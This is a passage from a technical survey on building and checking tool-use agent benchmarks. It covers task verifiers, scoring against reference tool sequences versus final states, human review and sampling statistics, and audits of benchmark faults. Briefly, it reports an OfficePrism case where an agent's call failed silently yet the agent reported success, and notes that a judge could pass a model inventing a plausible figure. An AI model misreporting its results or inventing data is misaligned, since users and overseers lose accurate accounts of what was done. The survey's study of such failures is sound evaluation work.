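The verifier therefore accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks, or 22%. Its precision is still high because few tasks were invalid. Accepting every task would have given a precision of 0.90. If half of the retail tasks had been invalid and the verifier had behaved the same way, its precision would have been about 0.79.

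The precision was measured on human-written tasks, but the verifier has to screen model-written ones. A larger share of those may be invalid before screening, and nobody has measured that share. The sample is also very small. With two misses out of nine, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 60%. Even the perfect result on the airline tasks is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 31%.

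The hints may explain how a bad task gets through. If the reference contains an action the user never asked for, an agent working only from the conversation would leave it out and fail. But the verifier has the action in its hints and may carry it out anyway.

Keren and colleagues also examined all 15 generated tasks that none of the tested agents had solved, and found every one valid. This is useful evidence for their tasks, because unsolved tasks are the most likely to be invalid. The check doesn't cover tasks with wrong references that at least one agent happened to match.

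With this low recall, the verifier also rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid retail tasks. TASTE makes its tasks harder in a later step, for example by having the user give misleading information, and each harder version has to pass validation again. If the harder versions keep failing, TASTE falls back to a milder version and finally to the original task. The benchmark's difficulty is therefore limited by what the verifier can solve with hints.

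### Costs and remaining errors

The methods compare as follows:

| Benchmark or method | Work needed | What is guaranteed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA | one program per template; almost nothing per item | correct answers for all values, if the program is correct and the question is clear | a faulty program or ambiguous template, repeated across the family |
| GeoLLM-QA | one model solution per item, plus human validation | nothing beyond what the validators check | scattered mistakes, especially missing calls |
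| GeoLLM-Engine | ten model solutions per item, including rejected items | the model reaches this state consistently | mistakes that the model makes every time |
| E-Bench | a simulated product; one generation run and three validation runs per task | the state is reachable, and at least two validators read the request that way | misreadings that the models share |
| MANTRA | two translations, repairs and solver runs; about 2.5 generated tests for each one kept | the searches find no conflict within 16 calls | mistakes present in both translations; longer sequences |
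| TASTE | about $2.50 per task for generation, hardening and verification | the calls run, and an agent with hints reached the final state | references that contain actions the user did not request |

The cost of repeated solving adds up quickly. GeoLLM-Engine's 100,000 items required at least a million solutions, not counting the rejected ones. TASTE's 278 tasks cost $725 in total, which is cheap compared with the hours of expert work behind each task in Gill and colleagues' hand-built benchmark.

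Methods that rely on models cannot detect a mistake that all the models involved would make. Using models from different developers reduces the number of such mistakes, but these models may share habits learned from similar training data. The remaining mistakes are also the most harmful to a comparison of agents, because they reward agents that misread the question as the generator did and penalize agents that read it correctly.

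For benchmarks built from templates, computing the references with a program is usually better than relying on agreement between models. GeoLLM-QA's 1,000 items came from 25 templates, so 25 programs could have computed most of the references for the answerable questions, provided that GPT-4 listed the slot values it chose. GPT-4 could also have written the programs. A person could then have read 25 short programs instead of 1,000 tool sequences, and tested each program on a few unusual values, such as a place with no images or a name that two towns share. Agreement between models is more useful for tasks with no common structure, and for checking that a question's wording leads a reader to the solution that the program computed.

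## Scoring an agent against a reference tool sequence

A reference tool sequence records one correct solution, but most tasks have several. One GeoLLM-Engine request asks for a map of all vehicle images around Pittsburgh from May 2023. The agent has to load the images, filter them by place, date and category, and plot the result. The three filters can run in any order, so at least six sequences produce the same map. An agent could also select the place with a different tool, or read a dataset's description first, which doesn't change the map. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, also allows for harmless differences in arguments, such as the maximum number of search results.

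Agents also correct their own mistakes. Styles and colleagues give an example from WorkBench in which the user wants a new task on the "Front end" board. The agent writes "Front End", gets an error message with the correct name, and tries again. The database ends up as the user wanted, but the agent has made one more call than the reference contains.

### Success rate and correctness ratio

Singh and colleagues scored GeoLLM-QA both by final state and by tool calls. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's final state matches the reference state. The correctness ratio compares the calls:

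R = max(0, 1 − N_errors / N_tools)

N_tools is the number of calls in the reference, and N_errors is the number of errors the agent makes. An error can be calling a tool that doesn't exist, calling one that isn't in the reference, leaving out one that is, giving a wrong argument, or using the wrong data source. The maximum keeps R at zero when errors outnumber reference calls.

The two scores can disagree in either direction. Suppose three agents attempt the golf-course request from GeoLLM-Engine, which has four reference calls (load, filter by class, filter by date and plot) and covers January 2015 to May 2016:

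| What the agent does | Errors | R | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the four calls, but ends the date range in May 2015 | 1 | 0.75 | wrong |
| Makes the four calls correctly after two unnecessary document searches | 2 | 0.50 | correct |
| Makes the four calls correctly, but plots before filtering, so the map shows every image | 0 | 1.00 | wrong |

The agent with the useful map has the lowest correctness ratio. The last row is possible because none of the five error types covers the order of calls, although Singh and colleagues describe R as measuring whether an agent calls the right functions in the expected order.

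R also penalizes substitutions heavily, because replacing a reference tool with an equivalent one counts as two errors, one for the unexpected tool and one for the omitted tool. In the WorkBench example, the reference has a single call, so if the scorer counts the misspelled attempt, R is 0 even though the agent completed the task.

### GeoLLM-QA's low success rate

The results below date from early 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced both models tested. The table shows six of the twelve configurations, and its GeoLLM-Engine figures come from Singh and colleagues' 10,000-task version. ReAct prompting has a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, chain-of-thought prompting has it reason step by step, and Chameleon breaks the request into single-tool steps.

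| Model and prompting | GeoLLM-QA correctness | GeoLLM-QA success | GeoLLM-Engine correctness | GeoLLM-Engine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct with examples | 95.0% | 33.4% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought without examples | 94.6% | 35.0% | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Chameleon with examples | 89.6% | 31.2% | 67.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct with examples | 89.4% | 33.0% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
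| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought without examples | 80.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chameleon without examples | 79.9% | 23.7% | 38.1% | 40.9% |

With the same ReAct prompting, GPT-4 Turbo made about three times as many errors per reference call on GeoLLM-Engine as on GeoLLM-QA, yet it succeeded more than twice as often. Part of the difference may come from GeoLLM-Engine's agreement rule, which removed tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved inconsistently. That rule doesn't explain the 60-point gap between GeoLLM-QA's two scores.

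One possible cause is that the few errors fell on calls that determine whether the task succeeds. A single wrong date in a long sequence barely lowers R but makes the task fail. However, there were probably too few errors to explain all the failures this way. GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct and examples made about 5 errors per 100 reference calls. If GeoLLM-QA's tasks average seven or eight calls, like GeoLLM-Engine's templates, that is about 0.38 errors per task, so at most about 38% of tasks contain an error, but 67% failed. For counted errors to explain every failure, the average task would need more than 13 calls, and Singh and colleagues don't report the average.

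The GPT-3.5 results are also evidence against this explanation. With the same prompting, GPT-3.5 Turbo made twice as many errors as GPT-4 Turbo, but its success rate was only 0.4 points lower.

Strict state matching is another possible explanation. Because the final state includes the map's position, a map with the right ships at a slightly different zoom level might not match. In the ReAct configuration with examples, GPT-4 Turbo returned 96.7% of the objects it should have found. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because recall doesn't penalize extra objects. Success rates on GeoLLM-Engine rose with a looser error tolerance, but that experiment doesn't show how much difference tolerance would make on GeoLLM-QA.

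The references may also be faulty. If a recorded call is wrong, an agent that makes the right call gets an error, so the 38% limit covers these cases too. The gap could be larger if the stored final state isn't the one the recorded calls produce, for example because it came from a different session. Every agent that followed the reference would then fail despite a perfect R.

The paper doesn't establish which of these causes matters most. Replaying every reference sequence and comparing the result with the stored state would reveal mismatched references. Scoring the map position and the data separately would then show how many failures were only differences in the map view.

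### How sequence scores respond to missing steps

R gives every call the same weight, as do many other sequence scores. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how seven scores respond to known changes in a workflow. Their 4,973 reference workflows are lists of steps in plain language, with a median length of six steps. They had language models alter 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps by deleting them, merging them into broader ones, or rewording them without changing their meaning.

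Four of the scores show the main patterns. Chain F1 matches steps by meaning and finds the largest set of matched steps that keeps the reference order. Precision is the size of that set divided by the number of steps in the new workflow, recall is its size divided by the number of steps in the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean. Kendall's τ compares the order of pairs of steps. BERTScore compares the meaning of the text. The fourth score comes from a model judge, GPT-4o with a scoring guide.

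| Score | Steps deleted (10%, 30%, 50%) | Steps merged (10%, 30%, 50%) | Steps reworded (10%, 30%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| Model judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

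Chain F1 falls steadily as more steps are deleted, but this mostly follows from how F1 is calculated. A six-step workflow that loses one, two or three steps scores 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67, whichever steps they are. The judge's score drops sharply with the first deletions, then barely changes between 30% and 50% of steps deleted. BERTScore rises between those levels because it compares the workflows from the first step and stops where the shorter one ends.

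The merging results matter for agents because one broad tool can do the work of two narrow ones. Kanda and colleagues treat merging as damage because their workflows should have one tool per step. In an agent benchmark, merging two steps may be a good solution, but it would still lower Chain F1.

Kanda and colleagues suggest raising an alert when Chain F1 or a related graph score falls below 0.75. That threshold misses 41.6% of the workflows with 30% of their steps deleted. It also flags about a fifth of the workflows that have half their steps reworded but contain no errors.

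The study didn't run the damaged workflows, so it doesn't establish which of them would fail. It also leaves out reordered steps, extra steps and wrong tools. Chain F1 should accept any valid order of the reference steps, but the implementation checks only the order in which the reference lists them. This rarely matters for these workflows, which are mostly simple chains, but it would penalize an agent that swapped two independent filters.

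### Alternatives to an exact sequence

The smallest change is to record a partial order, meaning which calls depend on which, instead of a position for every call. In the Pittsburgh example, loading must come before all three filters and plotting after them, but the filters can run in any order.

*ToolSandbox* (2024) applies the same idea to milestones, the events that must happen for a task to succeed. In one task, the agent may search the contacts before or after another preparatory step, but it must do both before it sends the message. The benchmark also defines "minefields", events that must not happen, and an agent that triggers one scores zero. Otherwise the score measures how closely the agent's actions match the milestones, so counting successes requires a pass mark. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any score above 0.55 as a success,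 which could let an agent pass with incomplete work.

A builder can also collect several solutions to each task. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, people demonstrate each task in different ways, and a program merges the demonstrations into a graph of screens and actions. *AgentLens* (2026) builds a similar tree from successful runs by coding agents, leaving out the run it is scoring so that no run serves as its own reference. These graphs cover only routes that have been taken. ElderBench treats an action as invalid if it matches no recorded path, even if it would have worked.

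Comparing final states avoids penalizing an agent for reaching the right result through a different sequence of tool calls, but the builder has to decide whether extra changes count as failures. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires the whole database to match, so an agent fails if it makes any extra change. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) requires only that the agent's changes include all the necessary ones. If a user asks to cancel one order and the agent cancels two, it fails under the strict rule but passes under the lenient one. The strict rule is safer for actions with consequences, as long as the comparison ignores harmless differences such as timestamps.

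A state comparison can catch errors that don't show in the conversation. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It chose the right account and tool but passed the text "False" instead of the logical value False. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent reported success.

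State comparison can't check the answer to a question that changes no data, as Styles and Miller point out about WorkBench, so these questions need a check on the reply. OfficePrism requires both the reply and the database to be correct. In the median configuration, agents passed the database check on 82.6% of tasks, the reply check on 74.9%, and both on 67.9%.

A state predicate is a program that tests whether the result meets the user's conditions, without comparing it to one stored state. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a predicate for each family of tasks. For a trip, any itinerary passes if the final state contains exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one suitable hotel stay, all within budget. Predicates suit template-generated benchmarks because one predicate can cover a whole template family if it takes the slot values as inputs. As with ToolQA's programs, a mistake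 such as a forgotten condition affects the whole family. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, therefore also specifies effects to reject, such as a duplicate support ticket or a skipped identity check.

Model judges are the most flexible option. *CIPO* (2026) instructs its judge to treat the reference as only one possible path and to accept equivalent tools. The judge can also return a verdict of partial completion, which the published success rate counts the same as full completion. *M^3-Bench* (2025) does not use judges to compare calls because they rarely check arguments carefully, may favor models related to them, and can give credit for a long explanation when the tool use was wrong. It pairs each of the agent's calls with at most one reference call to the same tool, in any order. Anyone can inspect the pairs, but the agent gets no credit for using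 an equivalent tool.

### Excluding tasks with several paths, or recording no path

Naik and colleagues kept reference sequences for GuardianAgentBench but excluded scenarios with several equally valid orders or argument choices, because human review found that these gave unstable references and inconsistent scores. They still allow independent calls to run in parallel. A model judge compares the agent's choice of tools, arguments and order with the reference.

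Reference sequences make it possible to diagnose failures, whereas a final-state comparison would show only that a task failed. Naik and colleagues found that omitting required calls accounted for 52% to 57% of stronger models' failures, while weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a bad call. Because it relies on reference sequences, the benchmark underrepresents open-ended work, where an agent has to choose between several reasonable plans, so its scores may not predict performance on such work.

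Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*, kept tasks with several solutions and deliberately recorded no reference sequences. Their 600 queries use 188 tools on 33 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each query has a reference answer, and a model judge decides whether the agent's final answer meets the user's need. (It agreed with the majority of three human experts on 55 of 60 sampled answers.)

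An agent can therefore solve a query in an unforeseen way. But the score doesn't show which step went wrong, and the judge has to infer from the answer whether the agent used a tool at all. The judge is told to treat specific external data as conclusive evidence of tool use, so a model that remembers or invents a plausible figure could pass if the figure matches the reference. Guo and colleagues also left out servers whose state changes, because they are hard to reset between tests, so the benchmark mostly tests finding information rather than changing it.

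Reference answers can also go out of date. For time-sensitive queries, Guo and colleagues recorded the answer that was correct at the time of annotation. With a stored tool sequence, they could update the answer by rerunning the calls instead of having somebody solve the query again.

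## Human checking of generated questions

Most benchmark builders have people check at least some of the generated items. How much this helps depends on which items the checkers see and whether they can see the machine's answer when they decide.

### What a reviewer sees and decides

To check the Ancona question, a reviewer needs the question, the list of tools, the starting state of the map, the reference calls, and the map and reply that those calls produce. The output of each call is useful too. If one filter leaves 40 images and the next leaves none, the fault is obvious, whereas the bare list of calls may look reasonable. The reviewer then has several decisions to make (the examples are invented):

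| Decision | Example of a fault | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question clear? | "Around Ancona" could mean the port or the province | No |
| Can an agent carry it out? | The dataset has no images of Ancona | Usually |
| Would a user ask this? | The question uses a database code in place of "fishing vessels" | No |
| Do the calls run? | The name of the detector is misspelled | Yes |
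| Does the result answer the question? | The map shows every vessel, including ferries | Only by comparison with a separate solution |

Assumptions that are built into the reference but never stated are easy to overlook. For *I-PTC* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools by writing programs, two authors read every task and looked for answers that depended on a detail missing from the question, such as the tie-breaking rule or the time zone.

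Perturbed questions need other checks. For AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, annotators confirmed that each infeasible task gave the agent a valid reason to abstain, and that the agent's instructions did not push it toward acting or refusing. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents on tools that fail. Its reviewers confirmed that the agent still had at least one way to recover after each inserted fault, and that the tool descriptions and hints did not reveal the answer.

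### What happens to a rejected item

The most direct response to a flawed question is to repair it. The two reviewers for *I-PTC* edited the question, the starting state or the scoring program until they agreed. Repair can be a large part of the work. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with emotional users, a program replayed the reference solutions to check that they worked. People also reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction.

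Discarding a flawed question is quicker than repairing it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether agents choose tools with more power than a task needs. Two reviewers judged each scenario, a third helped settle disagreements, and the researchers discarded any scenario that failed a criterion. This reduces coverage of complicated questions, which are more likely to fail review than simple ones. Generating replacements keeps the number of questions up, but the generator model will probably repeat its mistakes unless its prompt changes.

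None of these responses is enough when the fault lies in the template or its program. In an extreme case reported in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), 360 of the 945 tasks with stored reference calls (38%) had a reference that contradicted the question. One cause was that the program drew random values for the question and then new ones for the reference, so a question about one product could have the reference for another. Other references did not account for conditions such as "if it is in stock". A reviewer who repaired ten of these items individually would leave 350 wrong, while a small change to the program would correct all those with mismatched values.

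After rejecting an item, the reviewer should check two or three others from the same family. If they have the same fault, the builder corrects the template or its program, regenerates the family and has people check a fresh sample. If they don't, the fault is probably limited to the rejected item.

### Where builders placed people

For GeoLLM-QA, people came in at the end to validate GPT-4's solutions, but Singh and colleagues give no sample size or error rate.

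For GeoLLM-Squad, people wrote out the steps needed to complete each of GPT-4o's 56 sample prompts, seven for each of eight agents. GPT-4o used these solutions to draft references for the same prompts, and annotators checked the drafts and recorded the correct ones as "gold". GPT-4o then generated the 2,000 benchmark tasks with these gold examples in its prompt. Lee and colleagues state that vetting the samples was the only step that needed human annotation, so apparently nobody checked the generated tasks. The system's best correctness rate, 60.3%, therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o's unreviewed solutions, and some of the remaining 40% may be due to errors in the references.

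For MCP-AgentBench, Guo and colleagues first had people verify the queries. A model then attempted each query several times, and a second model judged the attempts. For each query with a low pass rate, experts worked out the cause and then revised the query, improved the model's answer or wrote a new answer. This keeps difficult questions that GeoLLM-Engine's agreement rule would have dropped. But if the model repeated a mistake and the judge accepted it, the mistake never reached an expert. Guo and colleagues don't report how many queries the experts saw.

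People can also supervise the generation process instead of checking the finished questions. *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) splits benchmark creation among language-model agents that plan, generate and verify, and the benchmark's developers give those agents feedback.

Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of their finished benchmark, *VoiceAgentBench*, which has 6,134 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Models wrote many of the reference tool calls. Two annotators checked 507 randomly chosen items (8.3% of the total, although the paper gives about 9%) and judged 496 (97.83%) correct. The other 11 had mostly small faults, such as "Chennai" as the location when the user had named Velachery, a neighborhood of the city.

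| Benchmark | What people checked | Final items checked | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLLM-QA | final solutions | not reported | not reported |
| GeoLLM-Squad | solutions to 56 sample prompts | apparently none of 2,000 | not reported |
| MCP-AgentBench | queries, and answers to those with a low pass rate | not reported for answers | not reported |
| VoiceAgentBench | a random sample of references | 507 of 6,134 | 11 (2.2%) |
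| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | every task | 580 of 580 | 101 (17%), corrected before release |

The last two rates are not comparable because the 17% covers tasks before repair and includes any fault that needed correction, while the 2.2% covers wrong references in a finished benchmark.

### What a sample can establish

VoiceAgentBench's 2.2% is an estimate, and another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend an exact confidence interval for such estimates. Its limits are the error rates p_L and p_U for which

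P(X ≥ 11; p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 11; p_U) = 0.025

where X is the number of errors in a random sample of 507. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.8%. In the whole benchmark, that means roughly 70 to 230 wrong references, with a best estimate of 133.

The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0.9% to 3.4%. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it performs poorly when the error rate is close to zero. If reviewers find no errors, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean the benchmark is certain to have none.

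A simple rule covers that case. If a share p of the items is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred checks without an error therefore leave an upper 95% bound of about 3%, or 30 wrong items in a benchmark of 1,000. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 checks. The rule applies only if the checks are random. A reviewer who reads the first 100 items in the file may see only two or three template families.

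When a builder only needs to know whether a batch is good enough to release, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. In one of their plans for a batch of 1,000 items, people check 428 and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong. A batch with 1% errors almost always passes, and one with 3% passes less than one time in ten.

In the sequential version, reviewers check one item at a time and stop when the outcome is clear. This saves the most work when the batch is bad. On a language dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, the sequential method needed 92 checks on average to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a fixed sample under the same quality targets.

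### Spreading checks over templates and variants

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling units large enough to contain related errors, such as whole sentences when annotators have labeled several names in each. In a template-generated benchmark, the corresponding unit is the template family.

If a reviewer picked 50 of the 1,000 items at random, each of the 25 templates would have about a 12% chance of having no item in the sample, so on average three would go unchecked. Picking two items from each template also takes 50 checks and covers every template.

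Jain and colleagues made the Indian-language items in VoiceAgentBench by translating English ones, so one wrong reference can appear in several languages. The 507 checked items may therefore contain less information than 507 independent ones, and the true interval may be wider than 1.1% to 3.8%.

Rare types of variant need more checks than a random sample would give them. A random sample of 50 from GeoLLM-QA would contain about five perturbed questions. Even if all five were sound, the upper bound on their error rate would be 45%. The hardest VoiceAgentBench tasks, in which one tool call depends on the result of another, make up 5.2% of the benchmark, so a random sample of 507 would include about 26 of them.

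*From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know the limits of their abilities, shows how checking a sample from each task type can reveal where errors are concentrated. Three annotators checked 141 items, divided almost evenly among three types of task. A majority confirmed 96.45% of the items, so five failed. The published rates imply that four of the five were among the 44 tasks that combine an agent's own abilities with external tools. The error rate for that type is about 9%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 22%.

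When some question types are over-represented in the sample, the builder has to weight the results by the size of each type. Suppose people check 100 of GeoLLM-QA's 900 answerable questions and all 100 perturbed ones, and find 2 errors in the answerable questions and 10 in the perturbed ones. The benchmark's error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Without weighting, it would be 12 errors out of 200 checks, or 6%.

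### Reviewers tend to accept the proposed answer

A confidence interval accounts for chance in choosing the sample, but not for errors that reviewers miss. Jain and colleagues showed their annotators the references and asked them to confirm them, and experiments on similar tasks suggest that people miss many errors this way.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas emission figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as AI-generated, but the researchers had prepared the figures and deliberately made some wrong. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as confused digits, about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for a valid figure.

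Agent benchmarks contain both kinds of error. A wrong date in a tool call is like a value from the wrong column. A missing filter, or a detector unsuited to radar images, is more like a broken rule, because the reviewer has to know what should be there.

These rates suggest that VoiceAgentBench's figure of 2.2% may understate its true error rate. If reviewers catch a share s of the errors and raise no false alarms, the true error rate is the observed rate divided by s. That gives 2.8% with s = 0.77 and 7%, or about 430 items, with s = 0.31. VoiceAgentBench's annotators may well have been more careful than paid volunteers on an unfamiliar task. But more than half of the scored figures in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers may be less alert when nearly everything they see is right.

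Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections than those who only had to click "incorrect". Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the first group also raised fewer false alarms. But for a benchmark, a missed error usually does more harm than a second look at a good item, so it makes sense to let reviewers flag an item with one click and have someone else repair it. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Participants skeptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, which is a reason to use several reviewers.

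Everyone in that experiment saw a proposed value, so it can't show how much the proposal influenced them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw suggestions with annotators who didn't, using 410 people who labeled quotes from community discussions by theme. For one set of quotes, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels without seeing them. When annotators saw the labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%.

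Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 out of 1 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels people made with its suggestions. A benchmark whose reviewers see the generator's solutions could inflate the scores of the generator and related models in the same way. Annotators also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

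Choosing a theme is more subjective than checking a tool call, so the effect on most agent items should be smaller. It could still be large where a question has more than one reasonable reading, because the reviewer sees only one of them in the proposed answer.

### Getting a more independent check

The strongest remedy is to hide the reference solution until the reviewer has solved the task using only the question, the tools and the starting state. A program can then compare the final states of the two solutions. If they differ, the reviewer may have made a mistake, the question may be ambiguous, or the reference solution may be wrong, so someone has to look at both solutions.

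The machine's answer is still useful after the reviewer has settled on their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by attributes of the speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgment. In earlier routine work, people's labels were usually right, but for many attributes people missed about half of the cases. The model found some of the cases they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian".

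People can also attempt selected tasks to check something specific, such as whether the tasks can be solved. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person took the agent's place on some of the tasks that every tested model had failed in every trial, and completed them. This is good evidence that those tasks are solvable, but it doesn't show how many of the other tasks have errors.

A second reviewer helps too. If each reviewer independently catches a share s of the errors, together they catch 1 − (1 − s)² of them, which is 95% for s = 0.77 and 52% for s = 0.31. The gain will be smaller if both see the same plausible solution and overlook the same fault.

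It also matters how the builder combines the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues had 100 AgentAbstain pairs checked, one annotator reported a flaw on 11 of them and the other two did not. By majority vote none of the 100 pairs is flawed, while counting every objection gives 11%. A single objection may come from the one person who noticed the problem, so it should lead to a discussion rather than lose a vote. (These three annotators were also authors, and a later round used three outsiders.)

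High agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems. Two reviewers for *Beyond Function Calling* initially agreed on 91.5% of 200 items. But if two people each accepted 95% of items at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example κ is (0.915 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.1, which is close to no agreement beyond chance. The actual value depends on how often the reviewers accepted items. Even a high κ doesn't establish that the verdicts are right. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* notes that its own annotators could be consistent and wrong because they had all seen the same reference.

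Screening by a model reduces the number of bad items that reach people, but it cannot replace them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, generated tool-calling tasks for training by starting from real tool outputs and writing tasks to fit. A model judge removed about half of the candidates. The researchers then mixed 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks in random order, and annotators judged them without knowing which were which:

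| Criterion | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 84% | 64% |
| Only one defensible answer | 82% | 66% |
| Recorded answer supported by tool outputs | 80% | 72% |
| All three | 78% | 38% |

The judge was clearly better than chance, but 22% of the tasks it accepted had at least one fault, and 38% of those it rejected were sound. It was weakest at detecting incorrect recorded answers, the most damaging fault in a benchmark. The difference there was eight points between two groups of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

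Benchmark builders who have people check only flagged items, as Guo and colleagues did for the answers in MCP-AgentBench, should also have people check a random sample of the items that passed. Klie and colleagues warn that errors found through automatic flagging give a biased estimate of the overall error rate.

### What review costs

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts examine agents' runs on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks to check whether the official scores were right. This took 89 hours of the experts' combined time, or 10.8 minutes per task (about 3.6 minutes per expert). At that pace, reviewing 1,000 tasks would take three experts about 180 hours in total, or one expert about 60 hours. These figures are only a rough guide to how long checking new questions would take, because the experts judged completed runs, and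 solving tasks blind would take longer.

At the rate Gill and colleagues estimate, 180 hours of expert work would build only 10 to 20 of their tasks by hand. Those hours would cost about $1,600 at the $8.53 to $9.18 an hour that annotators in Beijing earned for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, though specialists in satellite imagery would charge more. Full review is therefore realistic for a benchmark the size of GeoLLM-QA, but reviewing the 100,000 items of GeoLLM-Engine would take 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person.

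A team with only 60 hours to check GeoLLM-QA could have one person read every item quickly. Alternatively, three reviewers could spend about 40 hours studying the 25 templates and 200 items spread over every family and type of variant, leaving 20 hours for solving 40 items blind at half an hour each. With the second option, most of the scattered errors would stay in the benchmark, but the team would find nearly all the faulty templates and could publish an error rate.

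## Wrong questions and answers: how common they are and what they do to scores

In 2026, several teams checked published benchmarks for faults that review before release had missed. They usually found faults in between a tenth and a third of the tasks or verdicts they examined. Some of these faults lower every agent's score by a similar amount, while others change which agent scores higher.

### Kinds of fault

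A fault can lie in the question, the reference, the tools or the grader:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or infeasible question | The task involves a battery's charge, but the virtual machine has no battery | Too low |
| Wrong reference | The stored total includes flights that the customer is canceling | Too low, except for agents that make the same mistake |
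| Broken tool | A tool reports that it has updated a patient's record but changes nothing | Too high or too low |
| Grader rejects good work | The instructions call for chemical notation, but the grader looks for drug names | Too low |
| Grader passes bad work | The agent never processes a return, but the expected database is unchanged | Too high |

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, divide faults in much the same way, into instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment, with 14 subtypes. The scheme in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) has three groups and counts a wrong reference as a fault of evaluation. Neither has a category for a tool that misreports what it has done, a gap that Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*

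Many faults are mismatches between two parts of a task that each look fine alone. Tu and colleagues found one in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as biology and geoscience. The question directs the agent to a file called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. In another task, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script searches the list for the name "Foscarnet". A reviewer who reads only the question or only the code will miss both mismatches. Template-generated benchmarks are prone to the same fault when a program fills in the question and the reference separately. Some of the 360 faulty tasks in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* arose this way.

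### How often experts overturn a verdict

The experts who reviewed agents' runs for Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with 92 of the 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | database comparison and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | matching of calls and state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
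| LiveMCPBench | model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

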